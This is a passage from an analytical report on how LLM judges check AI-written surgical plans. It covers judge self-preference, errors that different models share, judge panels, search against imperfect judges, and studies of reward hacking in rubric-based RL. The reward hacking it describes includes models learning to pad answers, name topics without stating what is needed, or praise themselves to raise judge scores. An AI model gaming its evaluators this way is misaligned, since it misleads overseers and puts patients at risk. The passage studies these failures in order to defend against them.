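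*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a second medical study, found a more uniform bias. Eight judges assessed answers from eight models, and every judge favoured its own model's answers. Even judges whose answers ranked among the weakest did this, so answer quality can't explain the bias. Answer order, medical specialty and being told which model wrote each answer can't explain it either.

The format may explain part of the difference. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* measured self-preference partly by having judges rank competing answers, and Pombal and colleagues found that self-preference was much more severe when a judge compared two answers than when it marked criteria. This counts in favour of rubrics. By contrast, *CAREBench* (2026), a test of child safety, found no strong pattern of leading models favouring their own family. A developer therefore has to test a judge on the task to find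 out whether it is biased.

In SURGENT's published results, GPT-4o rated the feasibility of plans from all three versions of the system and gave the lowest average, 8.51, to the version that ran on GPT-4o. The Claude version averaged 8.65 and the DeepSeek version 9.33. Self-preference therefore can't explain why the DeepSeek version scored highest, though it could have raised the GPT-4o version's score.

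Inside SURGENT's search, a judge that favored all of its own model's plans equally would do little harm. If it adds 0.05 to all ten drafts, their order stays the same. If plans had to reach a pass mark, the bonus would let more of them through. In the failures on code, however, the judge overlooked particular faults, which can change the order. If it overlooks a missing stopping date, the faulty draft's score rises relative to the drafts that give one.

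### Family favouritism that disappeared

Apparent favouritism can also come from the mix of faults in a test. Ghafouri planted known errors in the work of two agents and at first found that judges were about 10 percentage points less likely to catch a fault in a run by their own model family. The difference disappeared once the analysis accounted for the type of fault. A judge will look biased towards a family if that family's runs contain more misreported values, which are hard for every judge to spot. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) discusses a related problem, in which a judge gives its own family's answers higher scores because they really are better.

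Only four of the six judges, the two gpt-oss and two Qwen3 models, scored runs by models from their own family. Ghafouri's result is good evidence that those four weren't lenient toward a familiar style. It is much weaker evidence about whether a judge misses errors caused by gaps in knowledge it shares with the planner. A program planted the errors, so they didn't come from gaps in an agent's knowledge, and a judge from the same family had no special reason to miss them. A planner's real mistakes may be harder for the same model to find when it acts as judge.

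### Errors that different models share

A developer could have a different company's model score the plans. That should reduce self-preference, but both models may still have learned the same false claims, since much of their training text is the same.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two models both accept a false claim:

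share that both accept = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁))√(p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares of false claims that each model accepts, and ρ is the correlation between their errors. Suppose the first model accepts 5% and the second accepts 10%. If their errors are uncorrelated (ρ = 0), 0.5% of false claims get past both models. If the second model accepts every false claim that the first accepts, 5% get past both. A correlation of about 0.34 gives 2.75%, as in the example of the writer and the judge.

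The team tested 15 open models from five families on true and false statements. After the team adjusted for the models' tendency to answer yes, the average pair accepted about 13% of the false statements.

The researchers also used probes, simple classifiers that read a model's verdict from its internal activity instead of its answer. With one kind of probe, the correlation was 0.36 for pairs of models from the same family and 0.26 for pairs from different families. But the share of false statements that both models accepted was only slightly lower for different families (8.9%, compared with 9.8%), and with another kind of probe it was higher (8.9%, compared with 8.4%). Across individual pairs, the share ranged from 0.5% to 29%. The judges' accuracy mattered more than whether they came from different families. The tests included none of the leading closed models, and the models that can reason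 before answering had that feature turned off.

Gorbett and colleagues also describe a way to find some shared errors without an answer key. The developer asks each model about a claim and its opposite, such as "one day off apixaban is enough for this patient" and "one day off apixaban is too short for this patient". If both models accept both claims, they must share an error. In most of the tests, these contradictions exposed 30% to 78% of the shared errors. But if both models accept only the first claim when it is false, their answers look the same as correct ones.

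Better models may be more likely to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found this trend. In that study, two models with no publicly stated connection, one from Google and one from the company Writer, gave the same wrong answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found the same trend among 130 models. Both papers predate the current models. Better models also make fewer mistakes in total, so a pair of them may still pass fewer bad plans than a weaker but more varied pair.

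### Panels of judges

Many developers use a panel of judges. Li, Li and colleagues (2026) reviewed 134 studies in *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* and list combining several judgements as a common technique, used partly to reduce self-preference. They also warn that judges may fail in the same ways as the models they evaluate.

When Pombal and colleagues had judges from five model families vote on GPT-5's code, the overestimation ratio fell from 20.15 to 4.18. The panel was still about four times as likely to mark a failed test as passed in GPT-5's code as in code from unrelated models. The quality of a panel's members mattered much more than the number of families. The judges also agreed more often than chance would predict on criteria that every model had failed. Since the right verdict on these was always "fail", the extra agreement can only come from shared errors.

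Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how much independent information a panel contains. The nine judges came from seven families and included GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. In the main test, they decided whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. A standard formula converts the average correlation between their errors into a number of independent votes:

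effective votes = number of judges ÷ (1 + (number of judges − 1) × average correlation)

The correlation between judges was 0.391, so the nine judges were equivalent to 9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2 independent votes. Adding more similarly correlated judges can't raise the total above 1 ÷ 0.391, or about 2.6.

The panel of nine judges got 72.0% of the answers right, while the best single judge got 71.8%. On two other sets of questions, the best judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points. When all nine agreed, their answer was still wrong about 9% of the time.

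Kohli drew equal numbers of questions with low, medium and high disagreement among people, and treated the majority view of 100 people as correct, so some of these errors are debatable. A developer also wouldn't know beforehand which judge would be best. The questions weren't medical, and none of the judges dates from 2026. Still, the result is similar to Ghafouri's, where all six judges together did only slightly better than the best one.

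A majority vote can even catch fewer errors than a single judge. In Ghafouri's study, a single judge caught 49% of misreported values on average, but the majority caught only 35%. An error that most judges miss gets through the vote, even if some judges flag it. All 18 of the more harmful faults that the majority missed were misreported values.

Rejecting a plan when any judge flags it would catch some of these, but it would also reject about a third of all correct runs if the six judges' false alarms were independent.

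### A second look by the same model

SURGENT's reflection step is a form of self-correction, in which a model reviews and revises its own work. Early research gave reasons to doubt that this works. In 2023, Huang and colleagues asked models including GPT-4 to review their answers to reasoning questions without outside feedback, and the revised answers were often worse. In 2024, Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati found that GPT-4 did worse on puzzles and formal planning problems when it criticised its own solutions. It did better when a program that reliably checked solutions flagged the wrong ones.

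GPT-4 is several generations old, and developers have since trained models to check their reasoning before they answer, so these results are weak evidence about how often a current model catches a mistake. Fox and colleagues, for example, found that GPT-5.4 was somewhat better at noticing omissions in clinical notes with its reasoning turned on.

More reasoning doesn't seem to remove self-preference, though. In Pombal and colleagues' test with simple instructions, Claude Sonnet 4.5's accuracy rose from 84% at its default setting to 92% at high effort, but its overestimation ratio also rose, from 0.98 to 1.63. GPT-5's ratio was 1.71 at low effort and 1.60 at high effort. These ratios are too uncertain to show that reasoning makes the bias worse, but there is no sign that it helps. *Chain-of-Models* (2026) cites research in which stronger reasoning models were more biased judges in several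 ways.

### When checking is easier than writing

A defender of SURGENT could reply that checking a plan is easier than writing one, so a model may recognise a good plan even if it rarely produces one on the first attempt. This is clearly true of some problems. Factoring a large number is hard, for example, but it is easy to check the factors by multiplying them.

Checking a plan can also be easier than writing one. *Capability-Grounded Agentic Planning* (2026) describes a system in which a language model proposes actions and ordinary software checks whether the remaining plan is valid before carrying out the next action. Finding a valid plan can require a search that grows exponentially, while checking a proposed plan only requires following its steps. But the software has an exact description of what each action needs and changes, and no such description exists for most clinical plans.

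Checking is also easier than writing when the error is a slip, such as leaving out the instruction to stop apixaban when the model would have given it if asked directly. The question "Does the plan give the date of the last dose?" will probably expose the omission. But checking is no easier than writing when the question is "Is one day long enough for this patient?", because answering it requires the same knowledge of the drug, the operation and the patient's kidney function as writing the plan.

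The checker may also have information that the writer lacked. SURGENT's search seems to give the evaluator less information than the model that proposes steps. In the published algorithm, the proposing model receives the patient's basic information and the task, while the call to the evaluator lists only the plan. If the software works as printed, the evaluator has no way to check whether the patient takes apixaban.

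The reflection step is better placed to catch what the planner missed, because it comes after the specialist agents have searched the patient's records and consulted guidelines. The same model could then notice a drug that wasn't in the information the planner had. Shi and colleagues didn't test the system without this step, so its contribution is unknown.

A developer could test whether a judge lacks information or favors its own plans by collecting unsafe plans that the same model wrote and clinicians identified. The model would score them twice, first as usual and then with the relevant guideline and the patient's medication list. If it catches the errors only the second time, it was missing information. If it still passes plans that contradict the guideline, but rejects the same errors in another model's plans, self-preference is the more likely explanation.

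## Searching and training for high scores

Even a judge with the relevant medical knowledge and no bias towards its own plans makes some random mistakes. A search for the highest score tends to pick drafts that benefit from those mistakes, so the judge can be accurate on ordinary drafts but much less accurate on the selected ones. The selection premise therefore needs to be tested separately.

### Why the judge overrates the winner

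Suppose a planner writes ten drafts that all deserve a score of 0.70, and the judge's scores vary randomly around that value with a standard deviation of 0.05. On average, the highest of the ten scores will be about 0.78. With 100 such drafts, it will be about 0.83. The top-scoring draft is no better than the others, and its score is higher only because of random error in the judge's scoring.

Real drafts differ in quality, so choosing the highest-scoring one still gives the patient a better plan on average, but the score overstates the improvement. If the drafts' true quality varies as much as the judge's errors do, the highest-scoring of ten will score about 0.11 above average, and only half of that difference will come from better quality.

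This arithmetic assumes that small errors are common and large ones very rare. A judge that is usually right but sometimes accepts a dangerous omission is riskier, because each extra draft is another chance to produce wording that it accepts. If each draft independently has a 5% chance of being unsafe but getting an excellent score, the chance that a set of ten contains at least one such draft is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. With 100 drafts, it is over 99%.

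Whether the planner returns that draft depends on the other drafts. The table gives the chance that the patient receives an unsafe plan that scored as excellent, assuming the planner always returns a draft that scored as excellent when it has one.

| How the unsafe excellent drafts score | 45% of drafts are safe and excellent | 5% of drafts are safe and excellent |
|---|---|---|
| Above the safe excellent ones | 40% | 40% |
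| Level with them, so the planner picks at random | 10% | 33% |
| Below them | 0.2% | 25% |

The top row could apply to the gallbladder patient, because leaving out the apixaban instructions makes a plan more concise. The right-hand column represents a difficult patient, for whom the model rarely writes a good plan. In that case, search is most likely to return an unsafe plan.

SURGENT's last ten drafts aren't independent, because they are built from only two shorter plans. If all ten share the same mistakes, the chance that the set contains an unsafe draft with an excellent score falls back to 5%, but the planner then has no safe draft to choose instead.

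### Redrafting until a plan passes

A planner can also keep writing drafts until one passes. In 2024, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan studied this approach using computer programs checked by incomplete tests. They found that extra attempts couldn't raise accuracy above a ceiling, because some wrong programs pass the tests. If wrong answers also carried a penalty, the best number of attempts was often small.

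The same reasoning applies to plans. Let u be the share of drafts that are unsafe, m the share of unsafe drafts that pass and s the share of safe drafts that pass. If the planner keeps trying until a draft passes, then

share of accepted plans that are unsafe = um ÷ (um + (1 − u)s)

The number of attempts doesn't appear in the formula, so more attempts can't lower the share of accepted plans that are unsafe. In the earlier illustration, about 22% of unsafe plans passed. If 95% of safe plans pass and 2% of drafts are unsafe, about 0.5% of accepted plans will be unsafe. For a difficult patient, for whom 60% of drafts are unsafe, about 26% of accepted plans will be unsafe.

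The worst case is a patient for whom the model can't write a safe plan, perhaps because it has learned the wrong interval for apixaban. If the judge has an independent 22% chance of missing the error in each draft, an unsafe plan passes 22% of the time if the planner gets one attempt and 92% of the time if it gets ten. Calling a clinician after the first rejection would protect most of these patients.

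Even the judge's score can level off as search increases. In *InfiMed-ORBIT*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) had Qwen3-4B, a small 2025 model, write either 8 or 40 answers to each medical question. Rubric scores were only marginally higher with 40 answers. They didn't separately check the quality of the highest-scoring answers, so the result doesn't establish whether the extra search made those answers better or worse.

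Shi and colleagues also varied the depth and width of SURGENT's search. The share of reference diagnoses that the system found peaked at 93.1%, with a depth of three and a width of five. It fell to 92.7% with a deeper search and 92.9% with a wider one. The researchers suggest that deeper searches add redundant exploration and unstable decisions, and that wider ones let in low-quality plans.

Such a dip could also occur because the judge overrated the winning plans, but the drops are tiny and could be due to chance. A deeper search also produces longer plans, so the amount of selection isn't the only thing that changes. It is also unclear which width was varied, since the paper calls it "beam width" but elsewhere sets the beam width to two. Most importantly, the study measured diagnoses found, not plan safety. Clinicians who hadn't seen the scores could help find the cause by rating the winning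 plans at each setting. If the judge's scores kept rising while the clinicians' ratings fell, overrating would be the likely explanation.

### Turning a rubric into a training reward

Search chooses among the plans a model already writes, while training changes which plans it writes for every later patient. The usual method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), works like this:

1. The model writes several answers to the same question, often eight or sixteen.
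2. A judge marks each answer against the rubric, and a formula turns the marks into a score, called the reward.
3. The training software compares each reward with the average for the group.
4. It adjusts the model so that answers like the above-average ones become more likely and answers like the others less likely.
5. It repeats this with new questions, usually for hundreds of steps.

The size of the adjustment depends on an answer's advantage:

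advantage = (answer's reward − group average) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

Dividing by the standard deviation can magnify trivial differences. In the earlier example, the plan that omitted apixaban scored 0.75 and the safe plan 0.74. If these were the only two answers in the group, their advantages would be +1 and −1, the same as if they had scored 1 and 0, so training would push the model just as hard towards leaving out the apixaban instruction. ORBIT, Wang and colleagues' training method, skips groups whose scores are nearly equal, which would avoid this case if its cut-off were above 0.01.

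Training also selects from far more answers than a search does. The medical runs in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) used 300 steps of 64 questions, with eight answers per question, for a total of 153,600 answers. If the judge accepts a harmful shortcut even occasionally, that shortcut has many chances to appear and be rewarded.

### ORBIT, Health-SCORE and RUBAS

ORBIT trains a model on medical conversations. For each conversation, it retrieves similar HealthBench cases and has DeepSeek-R1 write a new rubric based on them. Training on about 2,000 conversations raised Qwen3-4B's score on HealthBench's hardest questions from 7.0 to 27.5, and training on 28,000 raised it to 37.3. Qwen3-30B judged responses during training, but GPT-4.1 did the final scoring with physicians' rubrics for cases that ORBIT hadn't used.

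This is good evidence that the model learned more than how to get high scores from one judge. However, ORBIT's rubrics imitate HealthBench's, so the final test rewards similar qualities. With 2,000 conversations, the score for completeness rose from 0.8 to 38.1, while communication quality fell from 57.5 to 45.3. Wang and colleagues say that ORBIT is a research framework and that experts must oversee both the rubrics and the answers in any practical use.

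Yang, Janghorbani and colleagues (2026), in *Health-SCORE*, condensed HealthBench's criteria for health-data tasks into 29 reusable ones. A language model selects the relevant criteria for each question, about 11 or 12 on average. With this method, Qwen3-8B scored 0.345 on physicians' rubrics, compared with 0.278 with one generic criterion about following instructions. When all 29 criteria applied to every question, it scored 0.051. GPT-4.1 did the final scoring, but the description of the reward doesn't name the LLM that judged answers during training, so the two judges may not be independent.

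Some of the 29 criteria could reward bad advice if they are wrongly selected. One requires the answer to "provide a combination therapy", which would be harmful for a patient who needs one drug. The selected criteria also count equally in training, so overlooking a dangerous drug interaction can lower the score no more than poor formatting does. The team warns that models may learn stock phrases and excessive disclaimers while neglecting clinically important points that are harder to judge. The trained model's answers were about half as long as the original's, which rules out padding but not these other shortcuts.

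*RUBAS* (Loye, Su and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to agents that use tools such as file systems. It rewards an agent for choosing safe tools, giving them safe inputs, answering safely and being helpful. Ordinary program code checks every criterion except whether the agent refused a request, which needs a model judge. On four separate safety benchmarks, the average risk score fell from 52.7% to 15.9% for Qwen3-8B, but only from 37.1% to 28.2% for GLM-4.7-Flash.

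Scoring by code can still reward the wrong behaviour. Loye and colleagues added a penalty for empty reasoning because an agent might otherwise skip its reasoning to satisfy the safety rules. The larger Qwen3-14B still failed 78% of the tests in which a user's prompt contained a malicious instruction. The team says that RUBAS isn't a complete safety solution and that a person should still confirm high-impact actions.

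### Higher scores and worse answers

In four experiments from 2026, rubric scores rose while independent measures of quality stalled or fell. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, trained Qwen3-8B on medical rubrics with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded the same answers on HealthBench's hardest questions. Both judges' scores rose at first, but Claude's peaked at 31% around step 240 and then declined, while GPT-4o-mini's kept rising to 72%. A developer who saw only GPT-4o-mini's scores would have missed the decline and kept training.

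A stronger training judge helps a lot. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) had a panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 recheck each criterion that the training judge credited the model with newly satisfying. With GPT-4o-mini as the training judge, the share of these credits that all three panel members rejected rose from 39% to 65% during medical training. With gpt-oss 120B, it stayed between 15% and 21%.

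Both training judges wrongly gave credit when an answer met only part of a criterion, implied something it should have stated, or merely mentioned the right topic. An example would be accepting "bleeding control" when the criterion requires a stopping date for apixaban.

But a better judge couldn't make up for the rubric's flaws. With the rubric, the panel preferred the model trained with gpt-oss 120B to the untrained one on 85.8% of medical questions. Without it, the panel preferred the untrained model on 78.4%. On a seven-point scale, the trained model gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness and 2.91 for conciseness. About 90% of the rubric's weight rewarded answers for including particular content, and only about 9% went to checking that content was true or that something was absent.

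*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* suggests that adding up the criteria causes much of the damage. After training, Qwen3-4B's score on HealthBench's case-specific criteria rose from 26.6 to 32.1, but its score on a separate set of physician-written criteria for whether the answer gets the main decision right fell from 54.1 to 26.0. DeepSeek-V4-Pro graded both, while Doubao-mini had judged the answers during training. When told "My baby has a fever", the trained model wrote more than 10,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria, one of which requires the answer not to bury the referral in text.

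Edits to the untrained model's answers show why this happened. Naming a relevant item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the most important recommendation lowered it by only 0.9. A model could therefore omit that recommendation, name one extra relevant item and still get a higher reward. The next table shows the results after the researchers changed the reward.

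| Reward used in training | Case-specific criteria | Held-out criteria on the main decision |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Criteria added up | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Criteria added up, shorter answers | 30.4 | 27.1 |
| Same criteria, in groups that must all be met | 33.8 | 34.9 |
| Same criteria, one overall score | 34.9 | 36.7 |
| Rewritten groups with conditions for failure | 35.0 | 36.8 |

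Shortening the answers barely helped, but combining the criteria differently recovered about a third of the loss. The overall score did surprisingly well, given that Fox and colleagues found judges catch more omissions when they check each fact separately. Both results can hold if the harm comes from adding up the verdicts, because a system can check each item separately without letting easy items make up for failing an essential one.

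Every reward in the table left the held-out score below the untrained model's. The untrained model isn't clearly better overall, because its cautious answers missed most of the case-specific requirements. The held-out grades also came from a model, although GPT-5.6 Luna, shown the answers without a rubric, chose the untrained model's about 94% of the time.

These results make ORBIT's gains harder to interpret. Its final test used case-specific criteria, and scores on criteria of that kind also rose here while the main decisions got worse. ORBIT's answers may not have this problem, but its HealthBench score isn't enough to rule it out.

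*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) gave the judge a known bias, such as a bonus for answers that praise themselves. In the other three experiments, the researchers had to infer what the judge was getting wrong. Qwen3-4B learned to exploit the bias in six of eight settings, and its score without the bonus stalled or fell. Ordinary training raised its HealthBench score from 42.8 to 47.4, but training with the self-praise bonus lowered it to 36.1. The model began exploiting the bias between steps 68 and 478, depending on the run, so a short trial could miss the problem.

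None of the four experiments trained a leading closed model, and none involved surgical plans. SURGENT searches with its rubric but doesn't train on it, and a search over 25 drafts optimizes for the judge's score far less than training does. Still, the experiments show that a judge's error rate from before training may not hold afterwards.

### Remedies

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* revealed the damage by using held-out criteria, which take little work to apply once physicians have written them. They work only as long as developers don't use them for selection. If a developer trains 50 versions of a planner and keeps the one with the best held-out score, that score will be too high for the same reason the winning draft's score was.

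Using a different judge for the final check helps because the search hasn't selected plans that benefit from that judge's mistakes. Suppose 10% of winning plans are unsafe, as in the middle row of the first table, and the second judge misses 13% of them. If its mistakes are independent of the first judge's, about 1.3% of patients will get an unsafe plan. But if the planner searches again whenever the second judge rejects a plan, it selects for that judge's mistakes too. The second judge also needs different criteria, or none, because Mahmoud and colleagues' panel preferred the trained model when the panel used the training rubric.

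Penalties for false or unnecessary content address the imbalance that Mahmoud and colleagues found. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, recommending a needless high-risk test did not lower the score when the criteria were simply added up, but lowered it by 5.8 points when each group of criteria had a condition for failure. The benefit after training was small, as removing those conditions lowered the held-out score only from 36.8 to 34.5, a difference that could be due to chance. Penalties also have the same coverage problem as other criteria.

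Other remedies change the training. Yang, Guo and colleagues ignored a random 30% to 50% of the criteria at each step, so that the model couldn't rely on any one of them. Ignoring half of them raised Claude's average score late in training from 28.2% to 30.1%. *RubricArmor* instead repairs the rubric before training, on the grounds that methods like this leave its defects in place.

Stopping earlier would also limit the damage, but developers can't tell when to stop from the training judge's score. Mahmoud and colleagues had the model write answers with the rubric in view, then measured how much less likely it would be to write them without the rubric. With the weak judge, this gap stopped shrinking at about the time the panel's scores peaked, so developers can use it to decide when to stop. It doesn't show whether the model is safe at that point.

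The most direct test of the selection premise is a fresh expert review, in which clinicians examine the winning plan and one randomly chosen draft for each of several hundred patients, without knowing which is which or how either scored. If the judge misses many more errors among the winners, its accuracy on ordinary drafts is a poor guide to its accuracy on the plans that patients would receive. The developer would have to repeat the review after each round of training or change to the search, because either can lead the planner to make mistakes that are new to the judge.

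## Fixed rules, proofs and human review

Search and training can exploit a model judge because its verdict depends partly on a plan's wording. A fixed rule run by ordinary code doesn't have this weakness. For example, a rule that requires a 48-hour gap will reject a 36-hour one however the plan is worded. Such a rule can provide a guarantee, but a much narrower one than "this plan is safe".

### A rule for the gallbladder plan

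A fixed rule checks values in the plan or the patient's record against a condition written in advance. One rule might reject any dose above a limit, and another might reject a potassium order if the record has no recent potassium result. The same data always give the same result, and the hospital can reject any plan that fails even one rule.

Suppose a hospital wants at least 48 hours between the last apixaban tablet and an operation, or 72 hours before a spinal anaesthetic. It could give a program these instructions:

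1. If the medication list includes apixaban and the plan includes an operation, apply the steps below.
2. If the plan doesn't give a date and time for the last dose, reject it.
3. Set the minimum gap to 72 hours if the plan includes a spinal anaesthetic, and to 48 hours otherwise.
4. If the operation starts before that gap has passed, reject the plan.
5. If the record has no kidney test from the past 30 days, or the result is below the hospital's cut-off, send the plan to a clinician.

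The original gallbladder plan fails at step 2, regardless of its rubric score or how many drafts the planner writes. The table shows what happens in other situations, assuming the operation is at 8 a.m. on Thursday under general anaesthetic and the kidney test is normal.

| Situation | Verdict | Result for the patient |
|---|---|---|
| The plan puts the last dose at 8 p.m. on Tuesday (36 hours) | Reject | The planner has to lengthen the gap |
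| The plan puts the last dose at 8 a.m. on Tuesday (48 hours) | Pass | The gap is long enough |
| Same plan, but the patient takes Wednesday's tablets out of habit | Pass | The drug is still in the blood |
| The medication list omits apixaban | Pass | Nobody tells the patient to stop |
| The surgeon moves the operation to Wednesday after the check | Pass | The gap is only 24 hours |
| The patient gave up apixaban last year, but it is still on the list | Reject | The operation may be delayed for nothing |

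If the list includes apixaban and the plan passes, the program guarantees only that the times in the plan were far enough apart when it checked them. It checks the recorded data, which may not match the patient's actual situation. The hospital chooses the minimum gap that the program enforces. The 36-hour plan in the first row fits the schedule in the JAMA review, so another hospital's program might pass it.

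Missing entries are especially hard to interpret. If apixaban isn't on the list, either the patient doesn't take it or nobody asked, and the program can't distinguish the two. A stricter rule could require a recent entry confirming that someone asked the patient about blood thinners. That would catch cases where nobody asked, but the check would still depend on the entry being accurate.

The program also needs the time of the last dose in a date-and-time format, but SURGENT writes prose. The hospital could make the planner fill in a form as well, so that no language model has to interpret the text. But the form and the text might disagree. For example, a plan could have the right date on the form and still tell the patient to "continue all usual medicines".

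Fixed rules, like rubrics, cover only the cases they were written for. A rule about apixaban, for example, doesn't apply to a patient on a different blood thinner. Rules work best alongside a judge that makes different mistakes, which is how the combination in Ghafouri's test caught 97% of planted faults.

### Hard limits in an ultrasound planner

*FUAS-Agents* (Zhao, Bian and colleagues, 2025) describes a planner with hard limits of this kind. It plans focused ultrasound surgery, which uses sound waves to heat and destroy tissue, such as fibroids in the womb, without an incision. The plans come from Qwen3-14B, which the team trained further on more than 2,000 clinical records.

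A component called the optimizer checks every plan. Some checks compare it with physical limits, such as the maximum power of the device. Others retrieve the three most relevant passages from a library of guidelines and past cases, and look for contradictions between each passage and the plan. Every check gives 1 for a pass or 0 for a failure, and the optimizer multiplies the results:

validity = (all physical checks multiplied together) × (all guideline checks multiplied together)

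If any check scores zero, the product is zero, so every check works as a veto. SURGENT's formula, by contrast, could give 0.75 to a plan that earns no points for safety.

When a plan fails, the optimizer sends back an error report, such as "safety margin below 10 mm", and the planner starts again. After two failed revisions, the system stops and passes the case to a senior physician. This limit reduces the risk of approving an unsafe plan, because each new draft gives the checker another chance to miss an error. Suppose the model can't write a safe plan for a patient, and the checker has an independent 22% chance of missing the error in each draft. The patient then gets an unsafe plan 53% of the time with three attempts and 92% of the time with ten.

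The guideline check is weaker than the physical limits. It can't enforce a requirement in a passage that the search didn't retrieve. The formula also penalises only contradictions, so an omission might pass. For example, a plan that never mentions apixaban doesn't clearly contradict a passage about stopping it.

Four senior specialists rated the system's plans for 20 cases on a five-point scale. For compliance with clinical standards, 97.5% of the ratings were 4 or 5 with the full system, 72.5% without the optimizer, and 65.0% with the optimizer but without the library. Both the writer and the checker apparently need the guidelines. This is better evidence for a checker than SURGENT's results, because the researchers tested the system with only the checker removed. However, they removed the physical limits and the guideline check together, so the contribution of each is unknown.

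The specialists rated how compliant each plan looked but didn't count unsafe plans. The sample was also small, at 20 cases. Zhao and colleagues report no results for plans written by a newer model.

The physical limits also depend on estimates from other software. One program predicts the dose from the patient's MRI scan and details such as body mass index. The team measured its accuracy with the AUC, the chance that a model scores a random patient from one group, such as those who needed a high dose, above a random patient from the other. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect model has an AUC of 1. The dose predictor's AUC was 0.983 on the patients used to train it but only 0.714 on new ones.

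The data came from 210 patients, with about a fifth held back for testing, so the second figure is based on roughly 42 people. An AUC also measures only how well the predictor separates the groups, not how far its doses are from the right ones. Suppose the limit is 400 units, the program predicts 380, and the patient should have 300. The plan complies with the rule, but the patient may be burned.

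The outline of the fibroid can also be inaccurate. The software's outlines scored 0.66 without help and 0.86 after a clinician clicked on the scan one to three times, where 0 means no overlap with an expert's outline and 1 means a perfect match. If the outline is off by 5 mm, a plan that passes a 10 mm safety rule may leave a real margin of only 5 mm. A few clicks from a clinician to correct the outline could improve safety more than a careful reading of the finished plan, which may show no sign of the error.

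A developer can also tighten the limits to allow for errors. If predictions are usually within 20% of the right dose, the program could reject anything above five-sixths of the true limit. This would cause more false alarms and perhaps make treatment too weak to destroy the fibroid.

### Proving that a plan follows a guideline

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a system has a stated property in every case that a model of it describes, whereas testing covers only the cases someone tries. To check a guideline, a person translates it into logic and writes down the property it should have. A program called a solver then searches for a case that follows the guideline but breaks the property. If the solver shows that no such case exists, it has proved that the translated guideline has the property.

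For example, a guideline might have every patient stop apixaban 48 hours before surgery, while the required property is that no patient has a spinal anaesthetic within 72 hours of a dose. The solver would return a counterexample, such as a spinal anaesthetic 50 hours after the last tablet. The hospital could then correct the guideline before it harmed anyone.

An early attempt to do this in medicine was Protocure, a European research project of the early 2000s. Its researchers translated guidelines, including one on jaundice in newborns, into a formal language and used a theorem prover to check their properties. Translating the guidelines also exposed ambiguities and gaps in the original text. But the work needed experts in both medicine and logic.

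Language models can now do some of the translation of guidelines into rules, as in *Automatic Conversion of NICE Guidelines to an Executable Computational Model*. In that paper, the model also extracts facts about the patient from the record. A solver combines these facts with the rules, and a clinician can trace each recommendation back to a rule. The model extracts only facts that appear in the rules' conditions, which keeps the task manageable. But if no rule mentions apixaban, the solver won't receive the fact that the patient takes it.

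A solver can also check a model's conclusions against the model's own statements. *Toward Guarantees for Clinical Reasoning in Vision Language Models via Formal Verification* (2026) uses a solver and clinician-reviewed medical knowledge to test whether each diagnosis in a radiology report follows from the findings in that report. Filtering diagnoses this way made the reports more reliable but also removed a modest number of correct diagnoses. The solver tests validity but not soundness, so a diagnosis can pass even if it rests on a lung shadow that isn't in the image.

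The closest work to proving properties of an agent's plan comes from outside medicine. *Soteria* (2026) describes a system that checks a plan before the agent carries it out. The system tries to prove that every action's preconditions hold, that the plan can't get stuck partway, and that every route through it obeys the stated policies. Checking every route is useful for a branching plan, such as "postpone if the kidney test is poor, otherwise operate", because a reader may think through only the more likely branch.

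These proofs assume that each action has the effects listed in its description. If the description of "tell the patient to stop apixaban" lists the patient having stopped as an effect, the system can prove that the operation is safe to start. If the patient forgets to stop, that assumption is false, even though the proof's logic is still valid.

A proof can also succeed for a bad reason. In *When Verification Is Not Agreement* (2026), one language model wrote a formal version of the entry criteria for clinical trials, and another wrote a program to satisfy it. Verification could succeed through trivial shortcuts even though the models hadn't independently reached the same reading of the criteria. For instance, if a rule about the gap between the last dose and the operation applied only when the dose came after the operation, it would almost never reject a plan, and a program could satisfy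 it without checking the gap.

Testing the checker with fault injection can expose such shortcuts. The tester introduces a deliberate mistake and sees whether verification then fails. If it still passes after 48 hours is changed to 4, the proof didn't depend on the length of the gap.

The survey by Dantas and colleagues suggests that translation is the weakest point. On one benchmark, only 24.8% to 34.2% of language models' translations into a standard planning language had the right meaning. Most were well formed, so a solver would accept them and could produce a valid proof about the wrong rule.

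In one study of household agents, enforcing rules by checking each action as the agent took it cut unsafe actions by about 65%, but such checks cover only single steps or short sequences. For example, restarting apixaban on Friday and taking a course of ibuprofen may each be fine alone, but together they raise the risk of bleeding. No method in the survey combined reliable proofs with complete coverage, practical speed, a correct link to the real world and an agent that still did its job. The reviewers rated the evidence for seven of the survey's nine main findings as very low certainty, so the percentages may change a lot with more research.

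### Errors in the input data

A hospital needs to translate a guideline into rules only once, and its clinicians can check the result carefully before using it for thousands of patients. But a person or program still has to extract the relevant facts from each patient's record. If a language model extracts each fact correctly 98% of the time and a rule needs five facts, all five will be right for only about 90% of patients, assuming the errors are independent.

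*More Reasoning Is Not Always Better* (2026) describes MedDEx, a system in which a language model reads the record, ordinary code works through the guideline's decisions, and the model then writes the answer. The code can also calculate values that the record doesn't contain. The model no longer has to follow the guideline's branches itself, which removes one source of error, but if it misreads a value, the code will still apply the guideline to that wrong value.

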